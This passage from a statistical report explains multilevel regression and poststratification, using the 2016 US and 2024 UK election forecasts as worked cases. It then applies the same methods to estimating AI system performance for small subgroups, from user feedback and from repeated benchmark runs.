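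Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, think this is the wrong remedy for most social science. Real groups are almost never exactly equal, so the errors to worry about are getting the direction wrong or badly misjudging the size. Bonferroni leaves the estimates where they are and widens the intervals, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates together. For two equally precise groups, it changes the number of standard errors between them to

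$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z_{\text{direct}}}{\sqrt{1+\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is again the ratio of the sampling variance to the variance between groups. Suppose two direct estimates are 10 points apart, each with a standard error of 3.5, so that $z$ is 2.0. If groups typically vary by 3.5 points too, then $\delta=1$. Pooling halves the gap to 5 points but reduces its standard deviation only from 4.9 to 3.5, and $z$ falls to 1.4. When groups vary a lot, $\delta$ is small and pooling changes little.

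They tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, which make 28 pairs. When the true effects varied little, 7 per cent of the direct comparisons were significant, and only 63 per cent of those had the right sign. With pooling, 0.5 per cent of the comparisons were significant, and 89 per cent of those had the right sign. At least one significant difference appeared in 47 per cent of the direct analyses and 5 per cent of the pooled ones.

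On state mathematics scores, where the true differences are large, the pooled model identified more pairs of states as different than a classical correction did. Part of that gain may come from a looser standard, since a pair counted as different if 95 per cent of the model's draws favoured one state, which corresponds to a one-sided test.

The main objection is that all this depends on the model being right. In the simulations, the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. Gelman and colleagues accept that their approach relies more on the model and is harder to apply when groups have a complicated structure, such as combinations of sex, race and treatment. They also acknowledge that a classical correction is reasonable where true differences are close to zero, as in a study claiming that attractive parents have more daughters. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to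 compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) still described the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as unclear.

Kim's tests partly support the objection, because the pooled intervals failed most often for groups with very high or very low shares, which are the groups at the top and bottom of a ranking. Klein's and Mogstad's methods don't depend on pooling when analysts apply them to direct estimates, but they produce wide ranges. Adding a Bonferroni correction to MRP estimates is less useful, because it widens the intervals without correcting any estimates that the model has shifted to the wrong value.

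## What do comparisons between models reveal that an interval leaves out?

A credible interval describes the uncertainty within one model. Readers can't tell from it whether the model has shifted an estimate to the wrong value, but they can sometimes find out by comparing the estimate with another model's or with a result that becomes known later. Amaliah made both comparisons for Donald Trump's share of the 2016 presidential vote in each US state.

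### Five models of one election

The data came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which surveyed 64,600 people in 2016. The baseline model predicted whether a respondent had voted for Trump from age, gender, race and state. One alternative added education. Another split the race category "Other", which in the baseline combined Native Americans with everyone else outside the larger groups. The remaining two kept education but changed the outcome. One predicted whether respondents intended to vote for Trump, and the other predicted whether they identified as Republicans.

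On a map of the baseline estimates, Trump was below 50 per cent in almost every state, and only one state had a red tint. He won 30 states. Someone who didn't know the result could not have told from the map that the estimates were wrong. Intervals would not have helped much, because they describe how much the estimates might change with another sample from the same source.

Amaliah then plotted each state's estimate against Trump's actual share, with one panel per model. Each panel had a 45-degree line where the estimate equals the result. All five models underestimated Trump's share, with nearly all the points below the line. The model that included education came closest.

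In these small multiples, changing the predictors moved the estimates but didn't remove the error, which suggests that the models shared its cause. They all used the same survey, in which 41 per cent of the people who reported a vote had chosen Trump, compared with 46 per cent of actual voters. They also used population counts for all adults, many of whom don't vote.

The panels for the last two models reveal little about predictors, because those models measured something else. The voting intention model, for example, counted the 15 per cent of respondents who were unsure or didn't plan to vote as not supporting Trump, so its estimate of his support would have been too low even with a perfect sample.

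### Plotting the error

A scatter plot shows the overall relationship between estimates and results well, but the labels of 50 states would overlap. Amaliah therefore also plotted the error in each state, ordered by Trump's actual share, for the direct estimates, the survey's weighted estimates and the MRP model with education. Errors were larger in more conservative states. Amaliah suggests that the adjustments had not fully corrected for who answered the survey, or that the difference between adults and voters caused this pattern.

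Shrinkage can produce a similar pattern even when the model is right. Suppose every area has the same number of respondents and the model has no predictors. For an area whose true value is $\theta$, the expected posterior mean is

$$\mathrm{E}[\tilde\theta \mid \theta] = \mu + \frac{\theta-\mu}{1+\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\delta$ is the ratio of the sampling variance to the variance between areas. With $\delta = 1$, an area 20 points above the mean has an expected estimate only 10 points above it. If the true values are on the horizontal axis, the points therefore follow a line flatter than 45 degrees, and the highest areas look underestimated. If the estimates are on the horizontal axis, the expected slope is 1, because a posterior mean is the average of the true values that are plausible given the data. Amaliah found both arrangements in published plots.

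Shrinkage can't explain much of the error in the estimates of Trump's vote. An average state had nearly 900 respondents who reported a vote, so if states typically differ by 10 points, $\delta$ is only about 0.03.

The weighted estimates were by far the most accurate, but the plot was not a fair test because the survey's producers had adjusted the weights to match the same state election results used to judge accuracy. Before trusting such a plot, readers need to know whether the analyst used the benchmark to make the estimates.

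Nobody counts votes by race, so for racial groups Amaliah could only compare one model with another. One plot showed the ratio of the widths of their 95 per cent intervals. Splitting the merged category made the interval for Native Americans about 1.5 times as wide and left those for most other groups about the same. Native Americans made up less than 1 per cent of the sample, and the baseline's interval was narrower because that model assumed they voted like everyone else in the merged category. The wider interval therefore doesn't mean that the model with more categories is worse.

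### What analysts can check without a known result

For most survey questions, there is no election result to check the estimates against. The survey alone still allows one check, which is to plot each area's MRP estimate against its direct estimate, with larger dots for areas with more respondents. Small dots should lie well off the 45-degree line, because the model pulls those estimates towards its predictions. Large dots should lie close to it, unless the area's sample was unrepresentative and poststratification has corrected it. If an area has many respondents, a representative sample and a large gap between the two estimates, the model is probably missing something about that area.

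Another check compares the real answers with ones simulated from the model, as the Michigan COVID-19 researchers did. *Embedded Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) did this for food insecurity, simulating each subgroup's rate 5,000 times. The simulated rates centred on the observed ones.

Neither check can detect bias in who responded. A model of the Trump vote could pass both and still underestimate his share by several points.

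Analysts often choose between models by leave-one-out cross-validation. In principle, they remove one respondent, fit the model to the others, and record the probability it gives to the answer that the missing person actually gave. After doing this for everyone, they add up the logarithms:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $y_i$ is respondent $i$'s answer and $y_{-i}$ is everyone else's. A higher total is better. Software approximates this total from the posterior draws, without refitting the model thousands of times.

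Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tested whether this method picks the right model for MRP. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew an unrepresentative sample of 1,000 from each. Two of the four predictors strongly affected the outcome, and one of these also strongly affected who was in the sample. They fitted a model for each of the 15 possible combinations of predictors.

To measure how good each model's estimates really were, they used the interval score:

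$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2d}{\alpha}$$

The interval runs from $l$ to $u$, and $d$ is the distance by which it misses the true value, or 0 if it contains that value. Lower scores are better, and for a 95 per cent interval, where $\alpha$ is 0.05, missing the true value by one point raises the score as much as widening the interval by 40 points.

For predictions of individuals in the sample, cross-validation and the interval score agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98. For the population estimate, the correlation was only −0.53, and weighting the respondents strengthened it only to −0.69. Cross-validation still identified the best and worst models but ranked the others incorrectly. Analysts can't rely much on its success in identifying the best and worst models, because the true model may not be among those they try.

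Kuh and colleagues think this happens because individual errors can cancel when MRP averages the predictions. In an invented town, for example, support for a policy is 80 per cent among older homeowners, 60 among younger homeowners, 40 among older renters and 20 among younger renters. The four groups are equally large, so true support is 50 per cent. A survey of 1,000 people reaches the right share of homeowners, but 80 per cent of its respondents are older.

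A model that uses only home ownership estimates 76 per cent support among owners and 36 among renters, for a town average of 56. A model that uses only age estimates 60 per cent among older people and 40 among younger people, for an average of 50. The first model would score about 70 units better on the log scale in cross-validation, because ownership predicts individual answers better than age does. But the second model's town average is correct, because it adjusts for age, and age is where the sample was unbalanced.

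The second model would be a poor choice for a chart of owners and renters, because it puts both at 50 per cent when the true figures are 70 and 30. In simulations by Kuh and colleagues, the best model also differed from one small area to another. Cross-validation scores calculated separately for each area were not a reliable way to identify it. They were somewhat better for choosing between two priors for the same predictors, particularly in the smaller groups.

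The Michigan COVID-19 researchers used a cross-validation score to choose the model for both their trend lines and their county map. According to Kuh and colleagues' results, such a score is useful for rejecting a very bad model, but it can't establish that the chosen one is best for every county. An analyst with several plausible models can show readers more by plotting each model's estimates for the areas that matter.

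### Seven forecasts of the 2024 British election

The 2024 general election tested MRP models on a much larger scale. The British Polling Council lists seven final projections by its members, with samples of 13,556 to 42,758 people. The projections for Labour ranged from 420 to 470 seats, and Labour won 412. The average projection was 29 seats too high for Labour and 20 too low for the Conservatives. All seven were also too high for the Scottish National Party (SNP), which was projected to win 14 to 22 seats and won 9.

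YouGov reported that it had called 92 per cent of seats correctly and that every party's seats and votes fell within its bounds. *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* counts 573 correct calls for YouGov, or 90.8 per cent, the highest of the 17 forecasts it scored. More in Common's errors in the parties' seat totals were almost as small as YouGov's, but it called 25 fewer seats correctly. Wrong calls in opposite directions cancel in a national total, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual seat calls are right.

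Five of the firms gave ranges that can be compared with the result. The ranges in YouGov's *Tory seat total would also be a record low* covered all the main parties. More in Common's *General Election 2024 MRP* (2024) gave Labour a majority of 188 to 230 in 500 simulations, or 419 to 440 seats. The actual majority was 174, according to the University of Aberdeen's *2024 UK election results* (2024). In JL Partners' *Final J.L. Partners SRP Model Project Labour Winning 442 Seats*, the Conservative range shows what would happen if the polls moved 3 points either way. Research Live's *Survation MRP model estimates large Labour majority* gave Survation's ranges with a projection of 484 Labour seats, which the firm later cut to 470.

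| Firm | Labour (won 412) | Conservatives (121) | Liberal Democrats (72) | SNP (9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | 391–466, held | 78–129, held | 57–87, held | 8–32, held |
| More in Common | 419–440, missed | – | – | – |
| JL Partners | over 418, missed | 77–153, held | up to 69, missed | at least 10, missed |
| Focaldata | 433–456, missed | 94–123, held | 51–63, missed | 12–19, missed |
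| Survation | 447–517, missed | 34–99, missed | 49–73, held | 3–21, held |

Only one of the five Labour ranges contained the actual result, and 8 of the 17 ranges and limits in the table were correct. Focaldata also gave ranges for Plaid Cymru, the Greens and Reform UK, and missed all three by one or two seats. These are not separate tests, since they come from a single election and a seat wrongly given to one party is wrongly taken from another. Still, a reader who took the narrower ranges at face value would have been badly misled.

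YouGov's range included the actual result largely because it was wide. It extended 40 seats below its central projection of 431, while Focaldata's extended only 11 below 444. Swapping the two margins would have made YouGov's range miss the result and Focaldata's include it. Survation's final projection was so high that its range would have missed even with YouGov's margin.

The ranges probably differed so much because they covered different kinds of error. With 42,758 respondents and Labour at 39 per cent, sampling error alone gives a margin of about half a point. YouGov's range for Labour's vote share ran from 34 to 43 per cent, so it must have allowed for much more than sampling error. Focaldata calculated its constituency intervals from its posterior draws, which leave out uncertainty about choices such as how far to unwind.

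### Why models can agree and still be wrong

Seven firms with different models all expected between 420 and 470 Labour seats, which might seem strong evidence that the truth lay somewhere in between. But that depends on how their errors are related. Suppose firm $i$'s error is $e_i = b + u_i$, where $b$ is common to all the firms and $u_i$ belongs to that firm alone. The average error of $k$ firms is then

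$$\bar e = b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i$$

Adding more firms shrinks the second term but leaves $b$ unchanged. The differences between firms depend only on the $u_i$, so firms can agree closely no matter how large $b$ is.

The seven Labour projections had a standard deviation of about 17 seats. If the firms' errors had been independent and zero on average, the average projection would have had a standard error of about 6 seats. It missed the result by nearly five times that much, so the firms must have shared most of the error. Earlier in the campaign, the four models reported by The Conversation had a much wider range, which included the eventual result. The final projections agreed more closely, but all were too high.

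Much of the shared error came from the national vote. The British Polling Council also lists 19 final polls of vote share, and all of them put Labour on 36 per cent or more. They averaged 38.6 per cent, but Labour won 34.7. MRP relies on the same sorts of respondents as ordinary polls, and it can't adjust for characteristics missing from the population data. Hanretty (2024), in *Why wait for Survation?*, gives the example of interest in politics, which the census doesn't record.

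Just before the election, Hanretty wrote that Survation's MRP model could get national support wrong or could translate it into seats wrongly. Hanretty thought an error in national support was the greater risk but saw little evidence of one, partly because an earlier Verian poll, which had selected people at random, had given similar vote shares. Verian's latest poll had since put Labour only 15 points ahead, compared with 19 in Survation's model, and the actual lead was 10.

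Survation nonetheless put the probability that Labour would beat its 1997 total of 418 seats at over 99 per cent (Peat, 2024, *Final MRP poll drops and shows Tories are headed for historic defeat*). In a note added after the election, Hanretty attributed the forecast's error to the vote shares. A probability calculated from posterior draws can be that high even when the modeller can name a plausible way the whole model could be wrong.

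Pollsters disagree about what went wrong with the vote shares. Survation (2025) reviewed its final telephone poll, found no systematic fault in its methods and concluded that voters had changed their minds in the last days. The British Polling Council (2025) summary of a public event on the election describes the causes as unclear, and the overestimate of Labour as the largest since 1979 and part of a long pattern in British polls. That history makes late changes alone a less convincing explanation, because voters would have had to move away from Labour at the last moment in election after election.

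The five models of Trump's vote had the same weakness to a greater degree, because they all used a single survey. Comparing models shows how much the estimates depend on the choices that differ between them. To learn about errors the models share, an analyst needs outside data, such as past results.

### Stating past error

The British Polling Council requires members that publish voting intentions to also publish a statement about how accurate such polls have been. According to the statement, a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the poll's estimate and a 2 in 3 chance of being within 2 points. The Council took these figures from the final polls at every general election since 2001. An inquiry into the 2015 polls had recommended an interval for each party, and the Council responded with this rule.

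Pollsters previously quoted a margin of 3 points for a sample of 1,000, but that margin covers only random sampling error. The statement covers every kind of error that affected past polls, including errors that all the firms shared. It would also apply to a poll of 40,000 people, for which the usual formula gives a misleadingly small margin.

Even so, the 2024 polls did worse than the statement implies. For the five largest parties in the Council's table, 78 of the 95 estimates, or 82 per cent, were within 4 points of the result, and 55 per cent were within 2. For Labour, only 8 of the 19 polls were within 4 points, though another six were just 4.3 points out. Past error is a good guide only if the next election resembles earlier ones, and the record since 2001 covers so few elections that it can easily miss an unusually bad year.

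YouGov (2025) was still printing the statement with the same figures in October 2025, beneath national vote shares it had modelled with MRP. The statement doesn't cover seat totals or single constituencies, and estimating these is the main reason for using MRP.

The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) is more specific about local estimates. Its section on MRP reprints Hanretty's briefing, which advises journalists to ask about the sample and the characteristics in the model as well as the uncertainty. The briefing also explains that MRP needs a strong link between the outcome and those characteristics, so it would be bad at estimating how many people in each area have a particular hair colour. The question must also mean the same thing everywhere. A question about satisfaction with the local MP doesn't, because Labour voters in a Labour seat and those in a Conservative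 seat are judging MPs from different parties.

For polls in general, the guide recommends rounding to whole percentages and treating a split of 51 to 49 as roughly even. It also suggests waiting until several polls show the same movement before reporting a change in opinion. This is sound advice about changes, because a constant error cancels out between a firm's new poll and its last one. It is less useful for judging the level of support, as the 19 polls of 2024 showed. The guide lists the dates, method and sample size as details to include in a report, but not the uncertainty.

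Firms could state their past error for constituencies too. *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* calculated the root mean squared error of the vote shares across all parties and seats, which was 3.2 points for YouGov and 4.5 for Focaldata, JL Partners and More in Common. If the errors were roughly normal and centred on zero, 90 per cent of constituency estimates would have been within about 5 points of the result for YouGov and about 7 for the other three firms. These averages include many small parties, whose shares leave less room for large errors, so the margins for the leading candidates should probably be wider.

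## How is the behaviour of an AI system estimated for small subgroups?

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for each subgroup or context, and it runs short of data as quickly as a poll does. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by race, age and gender makes 32 subgroups, of which eight have fewer than ten people and nearly half have fewer than 25.

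The system under test predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days and selects the fifth with the highest scores for extra care. Suppose it would select 20 per cent of all Hispanic women over 80. A direct estimate of that share from a sample of six of these women has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. The false negative rate, which is the share of returning patients that the system fails to select, is harder to estimate because it uses only the patients who returned, and it can't be calculated if none of the six did.

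Evaluators often leave small subgroups out or merge them into an "other" category. Merging assumes that everyone in the category is alike, as in Amaliah's baseline model of the Trump vote.

### Borrowing from similar groups

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, applied multilevel regression to this problem for systems that give each person a numerical score, such as a risk of heart disease. The evaluator fits a regression that predicts the system's score from the person's actual outcome, subgroup and other characteristics, then simulates many scores for each subgroup and calculates error rates from them. To check the regression, Miller and colleagues compare it with a simple curve fitted to each subgroup's scores alone. If the curve predicts new data clearly better and no other regression helps, they advise going back to direct estimates.

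A speech recogniser produces text instead of a score, so this method can't estimate its error rate. Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure itself. In lightly adapted notation, their estimate for group $a$ is $\hat\mu_a = \beta_0 + \beta\cdot\phi^a$, where $\phi^a$ lists the group's characteristics. The coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{a}\frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\beta_0+\beta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

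Here $Z_a$ is the direct estimate and $\sigma_a^2$ its sampling variance, so small groups count for less. The second term penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives every group the same value. Cross-validation chooses a $\lambda$ in between.

For Hispanic women over 80, the estimate adds adjustments for being Hispanic, for being over 80 and for being a woman, each estimated from data on many other patients too. It can also include an adjustment for that exact combination, but data from six patients will rarely outweigh the penalty. The regression also uses clinical facts, such as the group's average number of earlier hospital visits.

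Herlihy and colleagues tested the method by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drawing 20 samples of 5,000 from them. They estimated six performance measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from model-based metrics were even narrower, but contained the true value too rarely.

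Two much simpler methods, which shrink the direct estimates towards an average without using group characteristics, were about as accurate as structured regression. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from shrinkage, as it did in Kim's survey tests. Structured regression has the practical advantage of a ready-made procedure for confidence intervals.

Shrinkage can't make up for data that contain almost no information. The tests detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate, but Herlihy and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of equal treatment, because the intervals were too wide to tell.

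They also analysed five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. At first the clips seemed to show that race and gender had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects (p < 0.001). When the researchers averaged each speaker's results before testing, the separate effects remained but the evidence for a combined effect disappeared. An evaluator can learn a lot about one person from forty clips of them, but much less about other people in the same group.

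These methods were designed for predictive models and speech recognisers. More recent work applies multilevel models to chatbots and to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools.

### Correcting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

The method closest to MRP uses the ratings people leave after talking to a chatbot. Few users leave ratings, and unhappy users are more likely to do so. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat the ratings as survey responses from an unrepresentative sample.

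The cells are topics, which software forms by turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts whose numbers are close together. A multilevel model estimates the share of good answers in each topic, pulling estimates for topics with few ratings towards the average. Poststratification then weights each estimate by the topic's deployment share, the fraction of real use that falls in that topic. The operator can calculate this share from its logs, because every conversation has a topic even if nobody rated it.

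The weighting corrects for topics that attract more ratings than others. It does nothing about unhappy users rating more often within a topic, which is the nonresponse problem that ordinary MRP can't solve either. Say a topic has 1,000 conversations, with 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. All of these explanations fit the counts perfectly:

| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who leave a rating | Dissatisfied users who leave a rating |
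| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 30% |

There are two counts and three unknowns, so a million more conversations with the same proportions wouldn't help. Morandi and Viswanathan use outside knowledge to set priors on the response rates. They assume that typically about 7 per cent of satisfied users leave a rating, and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Both priors are loose, and they set no such prior on the quality of the answers.

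They tested this on simulated feedback. They took 5,000 prompts from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, each with four answers that the language model GPT-4 had scored, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. By that standard 62.5 per cent of the answers were good. They then hid the scores and simulated which users would leave a rating, varying how much more often dissatisfied users could respond. The errors, in percentage points, were:

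| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Plain average of ratings | Topic weights and pooling only | With priors on response rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract says the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points across these settings, but the paper's results show that it was nearly right when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often. In that case the informative priors made the estimates worse, because they built in a correction for a bias that wasn't there. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond, the four models without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them estimated too high, at 85 per cent with an interval from 83 to 86.

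The informed model did best when its assumptions were close to the truth. The simulation drew the basic response rates from between 2 and 12 per cent, and the prior assumed 7 per cent, the midpoint. In the two middle rows, the typical ratios of response rates were about 1.7 and 3.2, on either side of the assumed 2.5. A real operator wouldn't know how close its assumptions were to the truth.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down on the operator's dashboard. This is harder than it sounds. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two response rates and $q$ the share of good answers, then

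$$\frac{\text{thumbs down}}{\text{thumbs up}} = \kappa\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

so nobody can get $\kappa$ from the counts without knowing $q$, the quantity they want to estimate. The suggested shortcut is to assume that $q$ is about one half. But putting the resulting $\kappa$ back into the equation gives a $q$ of one half, whatever the dashboard shows. The authors reply that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error, which is a fair defence of the interval but not of the central estimate. In their test, someone who ignored the ratings and always guessed 50 per cent would have missed by 12.5 points, about as much as the informed model did in its two worst settings.

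In 50 further simulations with a highest ratio of ten, the informed model's 95 per cent interval contained the true value every time, while the interval from topic weighting and pooling alone never did. The informed intervals were typically 40 points wide, and the others 6. An operator can learn from the informed intervals that the system is neither terrible nor excellent, which is probably all the ratings can support.

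Cross-validation gave the two models similar scores, even though their errors at that setting were 8 and 26 points, because both predicted the biased ratings about equally well. Kuh and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy in predicting respondents' answers can differ from its accuracy in estimating a population.

The way the method forms its cells is also a problem for subgroups. The grouping software found 18 topics and labelled the other 49 per cent of conversations as noise because they weren't similar enough to others to form a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan dropped these conversations, because a cell with so little data would mostly reflect the prior. An MRP analyst would keep the small cells and let the regression estimate them. Dropping them means the final figure leaves out unusual requests, which are often where an evaluator most wants to know how the system behaves. Even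 among the 18 topics, the largest errors were in those with fewer than 30 ratings.

### Multilevel models of test scores

In a laboratory test, the evaluator chooses the questions and grades every answer, so nobody can decline to respond. The data are still sparse and unevenly divided between groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The framework uses Bayesian multilevel models in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. The models move estimates at each level towards the average of the level above.

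In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, correctly answered 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is 78 per cent, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 66 per cent. Neither figure measures how well the model would do in use. If four fifths of a company's requests were about coding and the rest were about reasoning, poststratification, a method pollsters use, would weight the two scores by those shares and give 54 per cent.

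The framework compares two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. If the intervals are separate, the models are judged to differ, and if they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. As with groups in a survey, this can miss real differences. The rule for equivalence is riskier, because Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose one model scores 50 per cent, plus or minus 20, and another scores 60, plus or minus 3. The second interval lies inside the first, but with independent errors the difference could be anything from −10 to 30 points. Collecting less data therefore makes it easier to declare two models equivalent. Subtracting the two scores within each posterior draw, as with survey groups, avoids both problems.

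*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with three alternatives, using the same package. The strongest alternative was the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters of results at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average changes. On a test of agents, its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the multilevel model's estimates were four times less sensitive. This helps when each attempt is expensive, but a prior can make estimates steadier without making them more accurate, and nobody knows the true effect on a real benchmark.

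### Why 400 runs can be worth little more than 20

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run each task several times. Treating every run as a separate observation overstates the sample size, as it did with the audio clips. A survey would make the same mistake if it asked 20 people the same question 20 times each and reported a sample of 400.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the size of the error. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

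$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

where $\rho$ is the chance of success on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that chance between tasks. More runs reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, the average score was 48 per cent. The standard error was 0.073 when the calculation respected the tasks and 0.025 when it ignored them. The 95 per cent margin is therefore 14 points, and an evaluator who pooled the runs would report 5.

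In their example, 20 tasks are run 20 times each, and each task's chance of success is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a typical standard error of 0.068. Running each task 100 times would only reduce it to 0.065, while spreading the same 400 runs over 400 different tasks would reduce it to 0.025. An evaluator with a fixed budget for a small subgroup should usually write more tasks before paying for more runs, if they can afford to write them.

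Real agents may behave similarly. When Luettgau and colleagues ran several models on 165 tasks from a benchmark for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task, most tasks produced either all successes or all failures. On those tasks, the nine attempts after the first added almost no information.

The right standard error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. In the example with 20 tasks, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is only 0.020, because the tasks are fixed and the only uncertainty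 comes from the runs. For generalised accuracy it is 0.073, so the pooled figure of 0.025 is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimated both quantities for 22 language models on three benchmarks, using multilevel regression for generalised accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the regression gave similar scores to simpler methods and had narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions. Two systems can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

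The regression can also show what kind of data a subgroup lacks. The systems averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. Performance on the table questions varied more from question to question, so adding questions would help most there. Performance on the arguments varied more between runs of the same question, so repeated runs would be more worthwhile.

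On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to which questions were difficult for AI systems. A cell such as "expert-level questions" may therefore mix questions that are very easy and very hard for an AI system, and the label would be a poor predictor in a regression.

Shared error can also come from sources other than tasks. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a bootstrap that resamples the scenarios, then the settings within each scenario, and then the runs. Similar prompts can share errors too, so *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, groups them by meaning before fitting a multilevel model. On tests of resistance to attack, this reduced the average error by 4 to 73 per cent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports that repeated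 runs often vary more than independent coin tosses would. Allowing for this barely changed the ranking of agents, but it showed that standard methods had greatly overstated the certainty of the scores.

Adding more tasks does not remove all uncertainty. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and tracks its progress. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted multilevel models to results from 22 benchmarks. They measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would be the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored at least 0.94. Rankings of the underlying language models, which are meant to hold for any scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

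With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a language-model ranking on one benchmark rises only to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between language models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. In one of their two collections, each benchmark had only two or three. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. The pollsters of 2024 had a similar problem, since interviewing more people couldn't remove the error that all their samples shared.

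### What stands in for the census and the election result?

Most parts of an MRP analysis have a counterpart in AI evaluation, but the two that come from outside the survey are often missing:

| In a survey | In an AI evaluation | Does the evaluator have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent | A task or question, or a person whose speech or records the system processes | Yes |
| The same respondent asked again | Another run of the same task | Yes, but it isn't a new respondent |
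| Cell, such as women aged 18 to 24 in Ohio | Cell, such as Swahili medical questions | Partly, because the evaluator must choose or infer the categories |
| Census count for the cell | Deployment share | Often missing, except for the operator |
| Election result | Success rate in real use | Missing |

A census has agreed categories, but an evaluator who can label test questions by language and subject may not know the age or gender of the people who ask similar questions in practice. Software can group the questions by topic without this information, but the resulting cells change with the software's settings. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest varying the settings and distrusting the estimate if it changes.

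The operator of an AI system can count conversations by topic or language, often more precisely than a census office can count people. Outside evaluators depend on whatever the operator releases. If they don't know each cell's share of conversations, they can still estimate performance within cells, but they have to assume weights to calculate an overall figure, and equal weights are also an assumption. The shares change faster than a population does, as new uses appear and old ones fade, so last year's weights may already be wrong.

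The more serious gap is that AI evaluation has no equivalent of an election result to check estimates against. Pollsters learned in July 2024 that they had overestimated Labour, and by how much, but a company that overestimates the quality of its chatbot's medical answers in Swahili may never find out. Even Morandi and Viswanathan used scores from another model, GPT-4, as the truth in their test, and they acknowledge that AI graders have known biases, such as being influenced by an answer's length.

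The nearest substitute is a random sample of real conversations that people have graded carefully, and Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the model's estimate with one. This is feasible for a whole system, because about 400 graded conversations give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. But a subgroup that accounts for 1 per cent of use would have about four conversations in that sample. Reaching the same margin for the subgroup would take a random sample of about 40,000 graded conversations, unless the operator can identify the subgroup in its logs and sample from it directly.

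## How are subgroup results for AI systems reported now?

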